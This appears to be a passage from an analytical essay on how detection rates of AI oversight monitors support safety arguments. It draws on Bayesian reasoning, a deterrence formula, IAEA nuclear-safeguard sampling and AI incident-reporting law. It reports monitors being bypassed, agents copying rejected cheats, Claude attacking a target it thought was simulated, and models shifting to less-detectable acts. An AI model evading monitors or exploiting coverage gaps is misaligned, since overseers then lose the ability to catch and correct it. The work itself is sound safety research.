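Claim 6 concerns a model that is misaligned across a broad range of situations without anyone knowing. Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that such broad misalignment could have stayed unknown only if the safeguards had already failed to detect it. Bayes' rule supports this objection. Suppose Anthropic is 90% confident that its monitors catch 80% of misaligned acts and thinks there is a 10% chance that they catch only 5%. If the model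 has committed ten such acts and nobody has noticed, the monitors almost certainly catch only 5%. A safety argument therefore can't use the same high hit rate to show both that Claim 6's scenario is unlikely and that it would turn out well.

METR reviewed two parts of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but doubts the report's claim about Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It finds it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

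That review is about a different risk and does not measure the monitors. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, did examine the section that relies on monitoring, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), from earlier in the year, has more direct evidence. It describes a researcher who got past the monitors with modest effort. METR thinks this would be very hard for current models because the monitors also read the models' reasoning.

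Anthropic's rating may well be right, but with plausible values, monitoring supports it mainly for reversible harm in traffic that is well covered by monitoring. For irreversible harm or poorly covered traffic, the rating depends on premise 1, the judgement that these models rarely attempt anything catastrophic.

### Deterrence

Monitoring might also reduce the number of attempts. Suppose an agent gains G if it misbehaves and nobody catches it, loses L if somebody does, and gets nothing if it refrains. Misbehaving is worth (1 − H)G − HL on average, which is negative when

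H > G/(G + L)

If being caught is four times as bad for the agent as success is good, a hit rate above 20% is enough to deter it. If success is 99 times as good as being caught is bad, the hit rate has to exceed 99%. The hit rate here is the agent's own estimate of the chance that the developer will catch it and act.

False alarms weaken deterrence if they carry the same penalty as hits, because an agent that behaves well then loses FL on average, where F is the false-alarm rate and L is the loss from the penalty. To deter misbehavior, the hit rate must exceed (G + FL)/(G + L), where G is the gain from undetected misbehavior. When G and L are equal, a false-alarm rate of 20% raises the required hit rate from 50% to 60%. Careful reviews avoid this increase by clearing innocent agents before anyone penalizes them.

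Deterrence works on people who have jobs, money and freedom to lose, but it is less clear what an AI model has to lose. A developer can stop one run, but thousands of other copies may continue. A model that expects to be retrained or replaced soon anyway may lose almost nothing by being caught. As this loss, L, approaches zero, the hit rate required to deter the model approaches 100%.

The formula also assumes that the agent weighs consequences. Some misbehaviour may be more a habit from training than a calculation. In Vaid's experiments, some agents copied cheats that the shared record marked as rejected. An agent can also be wrong about its situation. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access. An agent that believes this has no reason to expect a penalty for attacking a target it thinks is simulated.

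An agent that does weigh consequences may switch to acts with a lower H. A model that behaves well because of the monitors would behave badly without them, so when deterrence works, the record of good behaviour is weaker evidence of what the model would do unwatched.

Researchers could test deterrence by telling agents different hit rates and checking whether misbehaviour falls as the stated rate rises. Until such tests show a clear effect, n should not be lowered in a safety argument because of deterrence.

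### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked with numerical detection targets for decades. Its inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Under the standard agreement, inspections are meant to detect the diversion of significant quantities in time and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

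A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which someone could make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The agency aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, because converting it for use in a weapon would not take much longer. In planning inspections, the agency has treated a detection probability of 90% as high, 50% as medium and 20% as low, and it usually keeps the probability of a false alarm at 5% or less.

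Inspectors use the target to decide how many items to check. If a store has N items, a thief would have to take d of them to get a significant quantity, and β is the acceptable chance of a miss, the number to check is approximately

N × (1 − β^(1/d))

For 200 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each, d is 8. Inspectors then need to check about 50 cans for a 90% chance of detection, 17 for 50% and 6 for 20%. By the deterrence rule, even a 20% chance would deter a government that stood to lose more than four times what it could gain. It is more plausible that a government has that much to lose than that an AI model does, because governments fear sanctions and war.

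The same methods work poorly in a large plant that handles plutonium in bulk. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and its measurements have a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. A loss of 8 kg then has a d' of only 0.1, and at a false-alarm rate of 5% the yearly accounts would reveal it 6% of the time. The loss would have to be about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities, for the detection probability to reach 90%. Comparing these figures with the target shows the weakness, which would stay hidden if the agency said only that it inspects the plant. The agency adds cameras, seals and more frequent accounting at such plants.

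The International Atomic Energy Agency learned that a good hit rate at known sites is little evidence of how well it can detect weapons work at unknown ones. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had pursued a nuclear weapons programme largely outside the material and places it had declared. The agency then sought wider access and more kinds of information, and later moved away from applying one set of inspection criteria everywhere. AI developers face a similar problem with traffic that no monitor checks.

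Nuclear inspectors have some advantages over AI overseers because plutonium has a known mass and the amount needed for a bomb doesn't change every few months. An AI developer can also set a target for each premise, but will have much more trouble estimating whether it has met those targets.

### False precision

Putting a number on a guess can make it look like a measurement. If nobody knows whether a model will make 1 bad attempt or 100, a calculation that assumes 10 may only mislead people. A published hit rate also gives the developer a reason to choose test cases that the monitor handles well.

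Using ranges fixes the first problem. Suppose the number of attempts in the worked case is between 1 and 100, the hit rate is between 40% and 95%, and the share of correct alarms handled in time is between 50% and 100%. The expected number of successful attempts is then between 0.05 and 80, which is too wide a range to justify a firm conclusion. More evidence about the number of attempts would help most, because that number contributes a factor of 100 to the range, while the other two figures together contribute a factor of 16.

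Using words instead of numbers doesn't avoid the problem. In 1951, American intelligence analysts described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues, who had all agreed on the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. "Somewhat likely" in a risk report could hide a similar disagreement.

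The objection still holds for some numbers. If a developer has no evidence on how often a model would try to copy its own weights, giving a figure to two decimal places is worse than admitting that it doesn't know. The developer can instead calculate how rare such attempts would have to be for the plan to be safe, as in the one-in-2,000 example, and let readers judge whether that rate is believable.

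### When yes or no is enough

Some safety claims don't need an error rate. An agent without a database's password can't use it to delete records. If a proof shows that a piece of software never writes outside a certain folder, no monitor has to watch for such writes. When a developer can remove access or prove a property, doing so is usually better than detection because it can prevent the first attempt.

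Somebody has to check that a safety claim is true of the real system. The tests in Anthropic's four incidents were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. A proof covers only the property it states and assumes that the hardware and the rest of the system behave as described.

These claims therefore lower the argument's estimate of how many attempts can do harm. If 1% of supposedly isolated environments are misconfigured and attempts are equally common in all of them, isolation stops 99% of attempts. Of the ten attempts in the worked case, an average of 0.1 would reach anything real, and 0.02 would get past a monitor with an 80% hit rate. A developer can't multiply these rates if the same mistake also disconnects the monitor, as happened with the contractors' conversations.

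### Error rates in laws and guidelines

Laws on AI oversight mostly require developers to have overseers and report incidents, and rarely specify how often the overseers may be wrong. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human overseers but sets no hit rate for them. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, it requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This is a both-rule, but the article sets no error rates for the two people. The Act does require developers to declare the accuracy of a high-risk system itself.

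Gaube and colleagues note that proposals for human oversight usually don't specify what the overseer should do. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Nobody can apply that standard without some estimate of misses. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

Incident reports could supply some of the missing numbers. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main rules:

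| Law | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious harm that has occurred, such as a death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Several kinds of serious harm, and also deception by a model that subverts its developer's controls and materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

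The EU rule excludes near misses, so the reports omit any attempt that a monitor stops in time. California's rule, whose definition New York's RAISE Act has adopted, can include an attempt at deception that did no harm, but only if the developer noticed it. To estimate a hit rate, a regulator needs to know both the attempts that monitors caught and those they missed, for the same kind of behaviour, and neither rule provides this information.

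Comparing developers by the number of incidents they report can reward bad monitoring. If two companies each have 100 reportable attempts at deception and their monitors have hit rates of 90% and 30%, the first will report 90 incidents and the second 30, so the company with the worse monitor will appear to have fewer.

Sidhu and colleagues find no standard requirements for monitoring and call this a significant gap. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 mentions false positive and false negative rates among the measures of an AI system's accuracy. A developer could reasonably apply these measures to a monitor built from a language model, since it is also an AI system. Medicine has a clearer precedent in the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on diagnostic tests, which recommends reporting both the share of sick patients a test identifies and the share of healthy ones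 it clears, with confidence intervals.

A law that required hit rates would also have to require the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, the coverage, and a description of the test cases. It would be much simpler to require a record, for every incident, of whether a monitor, a person or the resulting damage revealed it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Most of the incidents were service failures rather than misbehaviour by a model, but the same count for misbehaving agents would give a rough upper limit on the monitors' hit rate. With that study's figures, the limit would be 62%, and the true rate would be lower if some incidents went undetected.
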